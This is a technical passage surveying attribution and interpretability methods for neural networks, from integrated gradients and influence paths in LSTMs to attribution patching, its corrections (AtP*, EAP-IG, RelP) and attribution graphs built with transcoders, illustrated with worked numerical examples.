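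$$\sum_i a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha = F(x)-F(x')$$

This solves the saturation problem. In the earlier example, the words raised a gate's input from 0 to 5, which raised the gate by 0.493. Gradient × input attributed only 0.033 of that increase to the words, while the exact integral attributes all of it to them.

The other axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to have the same attributions. The half rule violates it. A sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, $\sigma(u) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(u/2)$, so a programmer could replace a gate of 0.8 with a tanh unit of 0.6 and compute $\tfrac12 s + \tfrac12(0.6)\,s$. For a memory value of $s = 5$, both versions output 4. In the original, the half rule gives 2 each to the gate and the memory value. In the rewritten version, it gives the gate half of the second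 term (0.75) and the memory value the other half plus all of the first term (3.25). Integrated gradients gives the gate 0.75 and the memory value 3.25 in both versions if the baseline is again a half-open gate and an empty memory.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace such failures to the chain rule. LRP and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replace the gradient at each unit with a ratio of differences between two points, and such ratios do not generally combine as gradients do. (In a chain of single numbers they do, because the intermediate differences cancel. The trouble starts when a unit has several inputs, as a product always has.)

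*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that DeepLIFT loses completeness and gives no meaningful results on LSTM gates. Arras, Osman and colleagues argue that the paper's results for recurrent networks are inconclusive because its experiments passed ordinary gradients through the gate products, which breaks conservation.

The two axioms do not rule out signal-take-all, however. Any path from the baseline to the input satisfies both, and different paths divide a product differently. Suppose the gate moves first, from 0.5 to 0.8, while the memory value is still 0. The product stays at 0, so the gate gets no credit and the memory value then gets all 4, as in signal-take-all. If the memory value moves first, it gets 2.5 and the gate gets 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single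 path that satisfies symmetry, the condition that a defender of signal-take-all would reject.

In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied integrated gradients to Google's LSTM translation system. Judging by eye, they found sensible word pairings. For example, the method attributed most of the probability of the German word "morgen" to the English word "morning".

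### Saliency that fades with distance

In Li and colleagues' sentences, "hate" still stood out in the gradient seven or eight words later. The gradient can vanish over longer stretches. In Ismail and colleagues' 100-step series, an accurate LSTM had no measurable saliency on the steps that determined the label.

Their explanation starts from the chain rule. The gradient for step $t$ contains one factor $\partial h_k/\partial h_{k-1}$ for every later step. If the recurrent weights are small enough, the terms that contain them die out, which leaves

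$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \approx o_k \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_k)\big) \odot f_k$$

This formula overstates how much the gradient fades. On the direct route through the memory cell, only the forget gate multiplies the gradient at every step, and the other two factors apply once, when the memory is read out. With an output gate of 0.8, $\tanh(c_k) = 0.5$ and a forget gate of 0.99, the formula leaves 0.003% of the gradient after twenty steps, while the direct route leaves 82% before the final readout and 49% after it. Fading on the scale they observed therefore requires forget gates well below 1, or saturation elsewhere.

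Their brain-scan experiment is better evidence that the problem is real. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was doing from a recording that ended with a rest period. A model trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so that period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top 10% of features by saliency came from it. Deleting that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Deleting the features that were most salient in their redesigned network lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM had relied on information that was not prominent in its own saliency map.

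Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient, which they took to represent more complex gradient methods. It is a doubtful substitute for integrated gradients, whose attributions must sum to the difference between the LSTM's output and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, prevents the attributions from all vanishing when the two outputs differ, but it does not guarantee that they fall on the right time steps.

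### What an absent sentence looks like

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to carry no information, and for text they use all-zero embeddings. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words towards zero. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the resulting scores on one task, and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause. An LSTM may also favour some outputs when its input is empty. In the language model that Jumelet and colleagues studied, the bias terms alone favoured singular verbs.

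Murdoch and colleagues, who settled on strings of full stops, also had to divide the scores for each review by their standard deviation to get reasonable values. This preserves the ranking of words within a review, but the scores no longer sum to the change in output. They excluded roughly 6% of the Yelp reviews because numerical problems made the results unusable.

Later researchers had no standard way to set up integrated gradients either. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests eight versions, one for each combination of two baselines, two step counts and two outputs to explain (the probability or the raw score).

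For models trained to fill in blanks, the mask token is a more natural baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that it should be about equally close to every word, because it has stood in for all of them, whereas an untrained padding token may be near some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares a model's output on sequences made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. For sequences of 25 tokens or more, the output was at most 0.08 for masks and at least 0.69 for padding. For a single token, it was about 1.4 in both cases, so even a mask is not neutral in very short inputs.

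The LSTMs discussed here had no mask token, and most current language models have none either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that predict each word from the words before it never learn to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information.

The points between the baseline and the input raise a similar concern, since an embedding halfway between a full stop and "terrible" doesn't correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) uses a nonlinear path whose points stay close to the embeddings of real words.

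Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that these faults come from the baseline or the numerical integration, not the axioms. They are largely right about the integration. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed attributions and the change in output equals the numerical integration error, so a user can measure this error and add steps to reduce it.

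In the gate example, ten steps give 0.432 instead of 0.493, and a hundred give 0.487. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps, but 100 to 1,000 for the translation LSTM. Poerner and colleagues used 50 on their LSTMs, which may have been too few. Transformers can need many steps too. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 for three language models and 1,000 for Qwen. The check can miss errors in individual scores, because they can cancel in the sum.

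Integrated gradients removes the arbitrary rule at each gate, but the user must still choose a baseline arbitrarily. Completeness holds for every baseline, so the axioms cannot be used to rule out a bad one.

### Influence paths

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied only how the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb, so they did not need to find an empty sentence to use as a baseline. Their baseline changes only the subject. For example, they replace the embedding of "boys" with the average of the embeddings for "boy" and "boys", which they treat as neutral in number. The output $y$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

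Influence paths divide the gradient among routes through the network. Suppose a word affects the new memory content $i\,g$ through both the gate, $i = 0.8$, and the signal, $g = 0.5$. If changing the word slightly changes $i$ at a rate of 0.1 and $g$ at a rate of 0.6, the route through the gate contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the route through the signal contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The gradient is their sum, 0.53. Freezing the gate, as signal-take-all does, removes the route through the gate.

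The same holds over many steps. The influence of a path $P$ is the product of the derivatives along its edges, averaged over the line from the neutral subject to the actual one. Multiplying by the change in the embedding turns it into an attribution:

$$a_P = (x - x') \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[\prod_{(m \to n)\,\in\, P} \frac{\partial n}{\partial m}\Big], \qquad \sum_P a_P = y(x) - y(x')$$

Errors in the scores of individual paths could again cancel out and leave the total correct. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses a related method to score paths in an image classifier, so it checks each path individually. With 64 integration steps, the error for a single path was at most a hundredth of a typical path's score.

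Lu and colleagues used the two-layer LSTM and the artificial sentences of an earlier study by Lakretz and colleagues. One path had the largest attribution in every type of sentence. With superscripts for the layers, it is

$$x_t \to g^1_t \to c^1_t \to h^1_t \to g^2_t \to c^2_t \to c^2_{t+1} \to \dots \to h^2 \to y$$

The number enters the first layer's memory as a signal, moves up to the second layer as a signal, and stays in that layer's memory until the model predicts the verb. The path doesn't pass through any gates. Lu and colleagues suggest that a signal can store more than a gate because its range, from −1 to 1, is wider.

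| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Main path's share, singular subject | Main path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The shares are fractions of all positive attribution. Even a 3% share is over a thousand times what each of the 41,561 paths would get if attribution were split equally, but the other paths still account for 97%. Lu and colleagues expect the main path's share to keep falling as sentences get longer.

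The influence of a noun between the subject and the verb followed the same kind of path, and its score was negative if its grammatical number differed from the subject's. The noun did not reduce the subject's share, so errors seem to come from a competing signal rather than from a loss of the subject's number.

Two of the 650 neurons in the second layer's memory consistently carried the most attribution. Lakretz and colleagues had identified the same two by switching neurons off. They had assigned one to singular subjects and the other to plural ones, but Lu and colleagues found both neurons influential for singular and plural subjects alike.

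Lu and colleagues checked the main path by computing the chosen signals normally and fixing the other gates and signals between the subject and the verb at their average values. They used averages because setting a gate to zero would block everything that passes through it.

| What the network computes normally | Accuracy, prepositional phrase | Accuracy, phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
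| Only the subject's signals | 70% | 69% |
| Only the other noun's signals | 48% | 50% |
| Everything except the subject's signals | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the other noun's signals | 93% | 99% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the main path accounts for most of the model's handling of number, but the table supports a weaker claim. Guessing gives 50%, and the subject's signals alone preserve only about half of the model's advantage over that. Removing the signals eliminates nearly all of the advantage, which shows that the model depends on them. But it doesn't show that the model depends on this particular path, because removing the signals cuts every route that starts with them, including routes that later pass through gates.

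### Why routes come closer to circuits

Word scores cannot show which parts of a network form a circuit, or what passes between them. The word "boys" can get a high score whether the model stores the subject's grammatical number in two neurons or spreads it over hundreds. An influence path consists of specific parts in a specific order, so a researcher can hold one of them constant and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

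Scores for paths, unlike integrated gradients for words, are also not implementation invariant, though they still satisfy completeness. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same integrated gradients for their input words, but they can have different circuits, and a description of a circuit should reflect that difference.

### Influence patterns in BERT

Scoring every path in a transformer is impractical. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that its models have at least $10^{11}$ paths when attention heads count as separate steps. The paper presents its method as a way to scale up the earlier work on influence paths, which involved three of the same four researchers.

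A pattern is a list of points that a route must pass through, and it stands for every path that does so. By the chain rule, the influence of all those paths together is the product of the derivatives between successive points, averaged along the line from a baseline, here the mask token. The search for a strong pattern has three steps:

1. Start with only the input word and the output.
2. At each layer, add the position in the text that keeps the most influence.
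3. Between each pair of layers, choose one attention head or the skip connection, which copies a position's vector forward unchanged.

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the points chosen in the third step. In sentences with a clause after the subject, the subject's grammatical number stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where a single attention head moved it to the verb. Similarly, the LSTM held the number in memory until the verb was due.

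Lu and colleagues tested the patterns by setting everything outside them to zero. Keeping the chosen positions gave accuracies of 96% to 100% on seven tests of grammar and sentiment, while keeping the same number of random positions gave 52% to 60%. But on two of these tests, the reduced model scored 98% and 99% where the intact model scored only 83% and 73%. The researchers had kept only the patterns of words that favoured the correct answer, which removed evidence for the wrong one. The test shows that the kept positions can produce the right answer, but it overstates how well they reproduce the model.

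When Lu and colleagues also restricted each step to a single attention head or skip connection, accuracy fell to between 56% and 89%. Replacing the skip connections with all the attention heads reduced it to about chance. They take this as confirmation that skip connections matter, but deleting the running sum that every later layer uses as input would probably disable a transformer on any task. Their search also keeps only one position per layer, so it can miss information that several positions carry together.

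## Attribution patching as an estimate of an intervention

The methods so far divide an output among the parts that produced it. Another view is that a part's score is meaningful only as a prediction of how the output would change if someone changed that part. On this view, the dispute over a forget gate of 0.8 and a memory value of 5 cannot be settled until someone specifies the change. With the other value held fixed, setting the gate to 0.5 lowers the product by 1.5, and setting the memory to 0 lowers it by 4. Both numbers are correct, and they need not sum to the output.

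*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as how much the output changes when one replaces the component's activation with its activation on another prompt. Under this definition, an attribution method gives an estimate of the contribution that can be wrong.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes the replacement and measures the result. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains it with a sentence for GPT-2 small to complete: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The model completes this clean prompt with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The output measure is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

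1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen place substitute the stored clean activation and let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Record how far the output measure moves towards its clean value.

Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name restores the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves directly to the last word of the prompt, because the model moves the information about which name was repeated there.

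The two prompts are almost identical, and patching between them does not detect anything the model does in the same way for both. For example, it cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next. Studying that would require a different pair of prompts.

The result of even an exact patch also depends on its direction. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. Suppose a behaviour needs both of two heads. Restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one destroys the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does nothing.

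The main practical problem is that every patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### A gradient in place of the intervention

Attribution patching, as Nanda set it out in 2023, estimates all of these effects at once. Let $a$ be an activation in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ the same activation on the other prompt, and $M$ the output measure. Then

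$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Together, the three passes take about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so a 100-token prompt has 120,000 head outputs to patch, and patching them one at a time would take roughly 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. Nanda calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

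Apart from the sign, the right-hand side is gradient × (input − baseline), where the input is an internal activation and a second prompt supplies the baseline. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call the edge version of attribution patching "essentially identical" to the baselined form of gradient × input, citing Shrikumar and colleagues for the latter. With a second prompt, researchers don't have to decide what an absent sentence looks like. Lu and colleagues avoided the same problem in their LSTM by using a number-neutral subject. However, researchers do have to write pairs of prompts that differ in the right detail, preferably with their words in matching positions.

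Because the estimate is linear, the scores of the heads in one layer sum to the score of that layer's whole attention output. Scores from different layers cannot be added in this way, because a later head's activation already includes the effects of earlier heads.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Suppose a component outputs $\tanh(a)$, and a patch moves $a$ from 3 to 0. The output falls from 0.995 to 0. The slope of tanh at 3 is about 0.01, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.03.

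Integrated gradients recovers the full change because it averages the slope over the path from 3 to 0. The relevance ratio $\tanh(a)/a$ also recovers it here. At $a = 3$ the ratio is about 0.3317, and 0.3317 × (0 − 3) ≈ −0.995. But the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, so it is only guaranteed to be right when the patched value is zero.

| Patched value of $a$ | Actual change | Gradient at 3 | Relevance ratio | Integrated gradients |
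|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| 1 | −0.233 | −0.020 | −0.663 | −0.233 |
| −3 | −1.990 | −0.059 | −1.990 | −1.990 |

The ratio is right again at −3 only because tanh is symmetric about the origin. At 1, it predicts almost three times the actual change.

When the patch is reversed, the gradient overestimates the effect instead of underestimating it. Moving $a$ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 0.995, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the prediction is +3. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found the same kind of overestimate in a small language model that completes Python documentation. They gradually moved the activation of a connection with an unusually high score towards its corrupted value. The output measure followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change.

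Normalisation causes a different error. It cancels any change in a vector's length, so the gradient is zero along the vector and the estimate omits that part of the patch. Suppose the stream at the last layer is (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (0, 1) on the clean one, and the output measure is the second entry minus the first after normalisation. Patching changes the measure from −1 to 1, a difference of 2, but the gradient gives an estimate of 1 because it omits the change in the first entry. Holding the length constant at 1 when computing the gradient gives 2, which is exact because the two vectors are equally long.

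Nanda found that attribution patching worked badly for whole residual streams and much better for the outputs of single heads, which are small compared with the stream. He also suggested freezing the normalising factor, as Ali and colleagues did to restore conservation.

### Edges, and integrated gradients along the way

A circuit consists of connections as well as components. In a transformer, the input to a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so one can patch the part that comes from a single earlier component $u$ and leave the rest alone. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, or edges. Nanda had already sketched the linear estimate for them, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). With $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, the score of the edge is

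$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

EAP ranks all the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

The method fails completely when the gradient of the output measure is zero. This happens with KL divergence, which measures how much the patched model's predictions differ from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

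Hanna and colleagues repair this by averaging gradients over blends of the two prompts, in a method called EAP-IG. With $x$ and $x'$ for the word embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score becomes

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

On a blended prompt, the predictions differ from the original ones, so KL divergence has a nonzero gradient. A component that is saturated on the clean prompt may also leave the flat region at some point in the interpolation. Hanna and colleagues use five interpolation steps.

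The estimate depends on where the steps fall. In the tanh example with 0 as the corrupted value, their formula evaluates the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and predicts −0.70 when the true change is −0.995. Using the midpoint of each interval (0.3, 0.9 and so on) gives −0.995, also with five gradients. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) makes this change to EAP-IG, which reduces the error without requiring more gradients.

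*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that even a single gradient at the midpoint closely estimates the effect of replacing a whole internal state. On mirrored sets of prompts, the usual estimate, which takes the gradient at the starting point, has about twice the error, in the opposite direction. A smaller tanh patch shows the same relation. Moving $a$ from 1 to 0 changes the output by −0.762, and the midpoint gradient gives an estimate of −0.786. Averaging the gradients at the two ends, which is equivalent to using each patch in both directions, gives −0.710.

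EAP-IG blends two prompts, which changes every activation in the model at once, whereas patching an edge changes only one. EAP-IG therefore does not apply integrated gradients to the intervention itself, and completeness does not guarantee that an edge's score equals its patching effect. In 2024, in work on sparse features, Marks and colleagues instead blended the activations of one sublayer at a time. This is closer to the intervention but needs more compute as the model gets deeper.

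Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced about equally good circuits. Averaging the gradients of the clean and corrupted prompts did nearly as well, falling behind on only one of six tasks. EAP-IG also did not consistently estimate patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its advantage therefore seems to come much more from finding a few essential edges that a zero gradient would hide than from accurate integration. On subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP.

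### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They were less concerned about unimportant components with high scores, because a researcher can patch the top-ranked components and discard those that have no effect, but nobody checks the ones at the bottom of the ranking. The team found two causes of these misses, and their method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

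The first cause is saturated attention. If the other scores stay fixed, an attention weight is a sigmoid of its own score. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.01, and patching the query raises that token's score by 6. The weight would rise to 0.80, but the slope of the softmax at a weight of 0.01 is about 0.0099, so the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.06.

AtP\* computes the new weights exactly. It combines the patched query with the original keys, runs the softmax, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

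$$\big(A_{\text{patched}} - A\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

The same method applies to patched keys. Keys are harder to handle efficiently because one key affects the attention of every later position, but Kramár and colleagues found a way to handle all queries and keys using less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true effect is +0.5. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large in magnitude, the component gets a score of about zero.

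The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves a score of 5, and blocking any of the other eleven, including the component's own, gives 0. The final score is 5/11, or about 0.45. It is close to 0.5 only because of the numbers chosen here, but any clearly non-zero score is enough to flag the component for a researcher.

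The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, an open language model. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects nearly cancelled it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

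GradDrop helps less when one averages over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation depends on the particular pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend attribution patching with only the softmax repair for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Neither repair guarantees that attribution patching finds every component with a large effect. One check is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked components, each subset all at once, and use the results to calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among those components.

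### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with $\delta_a$, the coefficient from the modified backward pass of relevance propagation. The score that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give a component is therefore

$$(a' - a)\cdot\delta_a$$

The computation again takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the coefficient as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass.

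The frozen normalising factor corrects the error in the example with the streams (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rule for activation functions corrects the tanh example. Neither correction involves integration, so RelP avoids the extra passes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP agrees more closely with activation patching than plain attribution patching does, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

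However, RelP's formula mixes two baselines. Its coefficients come from rules for dividing up a whole output, which amounts to a comparison with zero. RelP multiplies them by the difference in activations between two real prompts, and the patched activation is rarely zero. The tanh table shows the result for a patched value of 1.

The half rule for gated MLPs has the same difficulty. Take two branches with values of 0.8 and 5, and leave the activation function aside. The correct prediction depends on the patch:

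| Patch | Actual change in the product | Gradient | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set both branches to zero | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Set only the gate to zero | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Raise both branches by 10% | +0.84 | +0.80 | +0.40 |

The half rule gives the exact effect of removing the vector that both branches read, but it predicts about half the effect of a small change. Two prompts that differ in a single word may well produce small changes in many places. Comparing the scores with activation patching by correlation, as theirs does, may not reveal this error, because a correlation does not change when all the scores are too small by the same factor.

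RelP also freezes the attention pattern, so it assigns no credit for changing where a later head attends. In the sentence about John and Mary, Nanda's edge scores show a head in layer 8 acting through the queries of the heads that copy the name, an effect RelP cannot capture. AtP\* instead recomputes the pattern exactly.

*Whose Effect Is It?* found that 90% of the effect of replacing a whole state remained when the attention weights were frozen. This fraction probably varies with the task and the patch.

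### Curvature and a few exact measurements

Two methods from 2026 keep the ordinary gradient and try to correct its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta = a' - a$ for the patch and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

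A program can compute $H\delta$ by differentiating the gradient again, without building $H$. Each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass.

In the tanh example, the second term is −0.09, which moves the prediction from −0.03 to −0.12. This term uses only the curvature at 3, and most of the bend in the curve is far from there. Zhang and Wang expect this problem with large patches, so they split the patch into several smaller ones, each with its own gradient and correction. With five steps, the prediction is −0.977.

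Zhang and Wang also use the second term to detect unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and call the result a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the tanh example the score is 3, which correctly flags a component whose effect the one-step correction would still badly underestimate. Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component with attribution patching and correcting only those that the reliability score flags.

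They also argue that repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete because the main error arises in the layers after the patched component. In their tests, the curvature of the whole network was almost uncorrelated with that of the patched neuron's activation function, and correcting for the neuron's curvature made the estimates worse. This is good evidence against correcting neurons by their local curvature, but AtP\* instead evaluates the softmax exactly and uses GradDrop to target effects that pass through later layers. The argument does apply to everything after the softmax, which AtP\* still treats as linear.

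*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces a method, Guided-AP, that makes no assumption about where the error comes from. Guided-AP actually patches a small sample of components, chosen to cover the full range of scores. It then adds the median difference between the measured and estimated effects to the score of every unmeasured component. The rest of the budget is used to patch the components with the largest scores.

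The correction works only if the errors mostly have the same sign. They often did on single prompts, and the correction reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch more high-scoring components.

Each component's error also tends to be similar across prompts within a task. Researchers can therefore measure the effects of patching on a few prompts and use them to correct the estimate of each component's average effect separately, without patching on new prompts. If a component's error changes sign between prompts, this correction will not help, and they have to measure that component's effect directly.

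### Paraphrases in place of a second prompt

All of these estimates depend on the choice of the second prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to find circuits without one. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses several paraphrases of each example of a task:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and average over the paraphrases of each example.
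2. Separately for the attention heads and the MLP of each layer, stack these averages into a matrix. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the few directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share in those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by a measure of how consistently the gradients of that layer's heads or MLP point the same way across examples.

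The idea is that paraphrases of a prompt produce gradients with a shared component due to the task and a varying component due to the wording. On twelve tasks in two small models, the resulting rankings were about as good as, or better than, those from EAP and its variants.

The scores do not estimate the effect of an intervention. They contain no difference between two activations, so they cannot predict how far, or in which direction, the model's output would move if someone replaced a head's output. They also cover only the weights a head uses to read and write values, not those that compute its queries and keys. To test the rankings, the researchers still had to replace the activations of the top-ranked components with corrupted ones and measure the change in the model's output.

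## Attribution graphs and the linear model behind them

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation of a nonlinear network, and most fixes to it try to reduce the resulting error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead build a second model for each prompt. It has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt, but its interpretable units affect one another linearly. They consider attribution well defined where the computation is linear, because each term of a sum then has one obvious contribution. They therefore attribute within this second model and draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the units active on the prompt and whose edges are each unit's linear contribution to later ones.

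### Transcoders

The main obstacle is the MLP. Its neurons apply a nonlinear function, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the second problem. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. But an SAE describes the activation at only one point, and the nonlinear MLP still lies between the features before the MLP and those after it. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at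 least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

Like an MLP, a transcoder contains a nonlinear function, usually a ReLU or a similar function. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, explain why they accept this nonlinearity but not the MLP's. An active ReLU feature passes its input on unchanged, so an earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight that is the same on every prompt. This would also be true of ordinary ReLU neurons, although most current models use smoother functions and gates. They also argue that sparsity makes the units at both ends of the weight interpretable.

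Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $r^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, r^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

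JumpReLU outputs its input if the input exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features.

The cross-layer design makes the graphs smaller. Language models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer would each need a near-copy of the same feature. However, a cross-layer transcoder has many more weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

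### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder changes the model's behaviour, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so they excluded the easiest cases.) Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

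1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalising denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the recorded activations and put its reconstruction in place of each MLP output.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.

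This local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt, and its only remaining nonlinear functions are the features' own thresholds. The match is guaranteed by construction. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce it, because the constants from step 3 would then equal the MLPs' full output. The match is therefore no evidence that the features work the way the original model does, so researchers test this by perturbing the features.

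The constants appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found in a joint report that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

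$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d^{\,\ell}_s)^\top J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here $d^{\,\ell}_s$ is the decoder vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector that the target uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ is the linear map that carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the target through residual connections and frozen attention. One backward pass gives all of a target's incoming edges, provided the program blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators.

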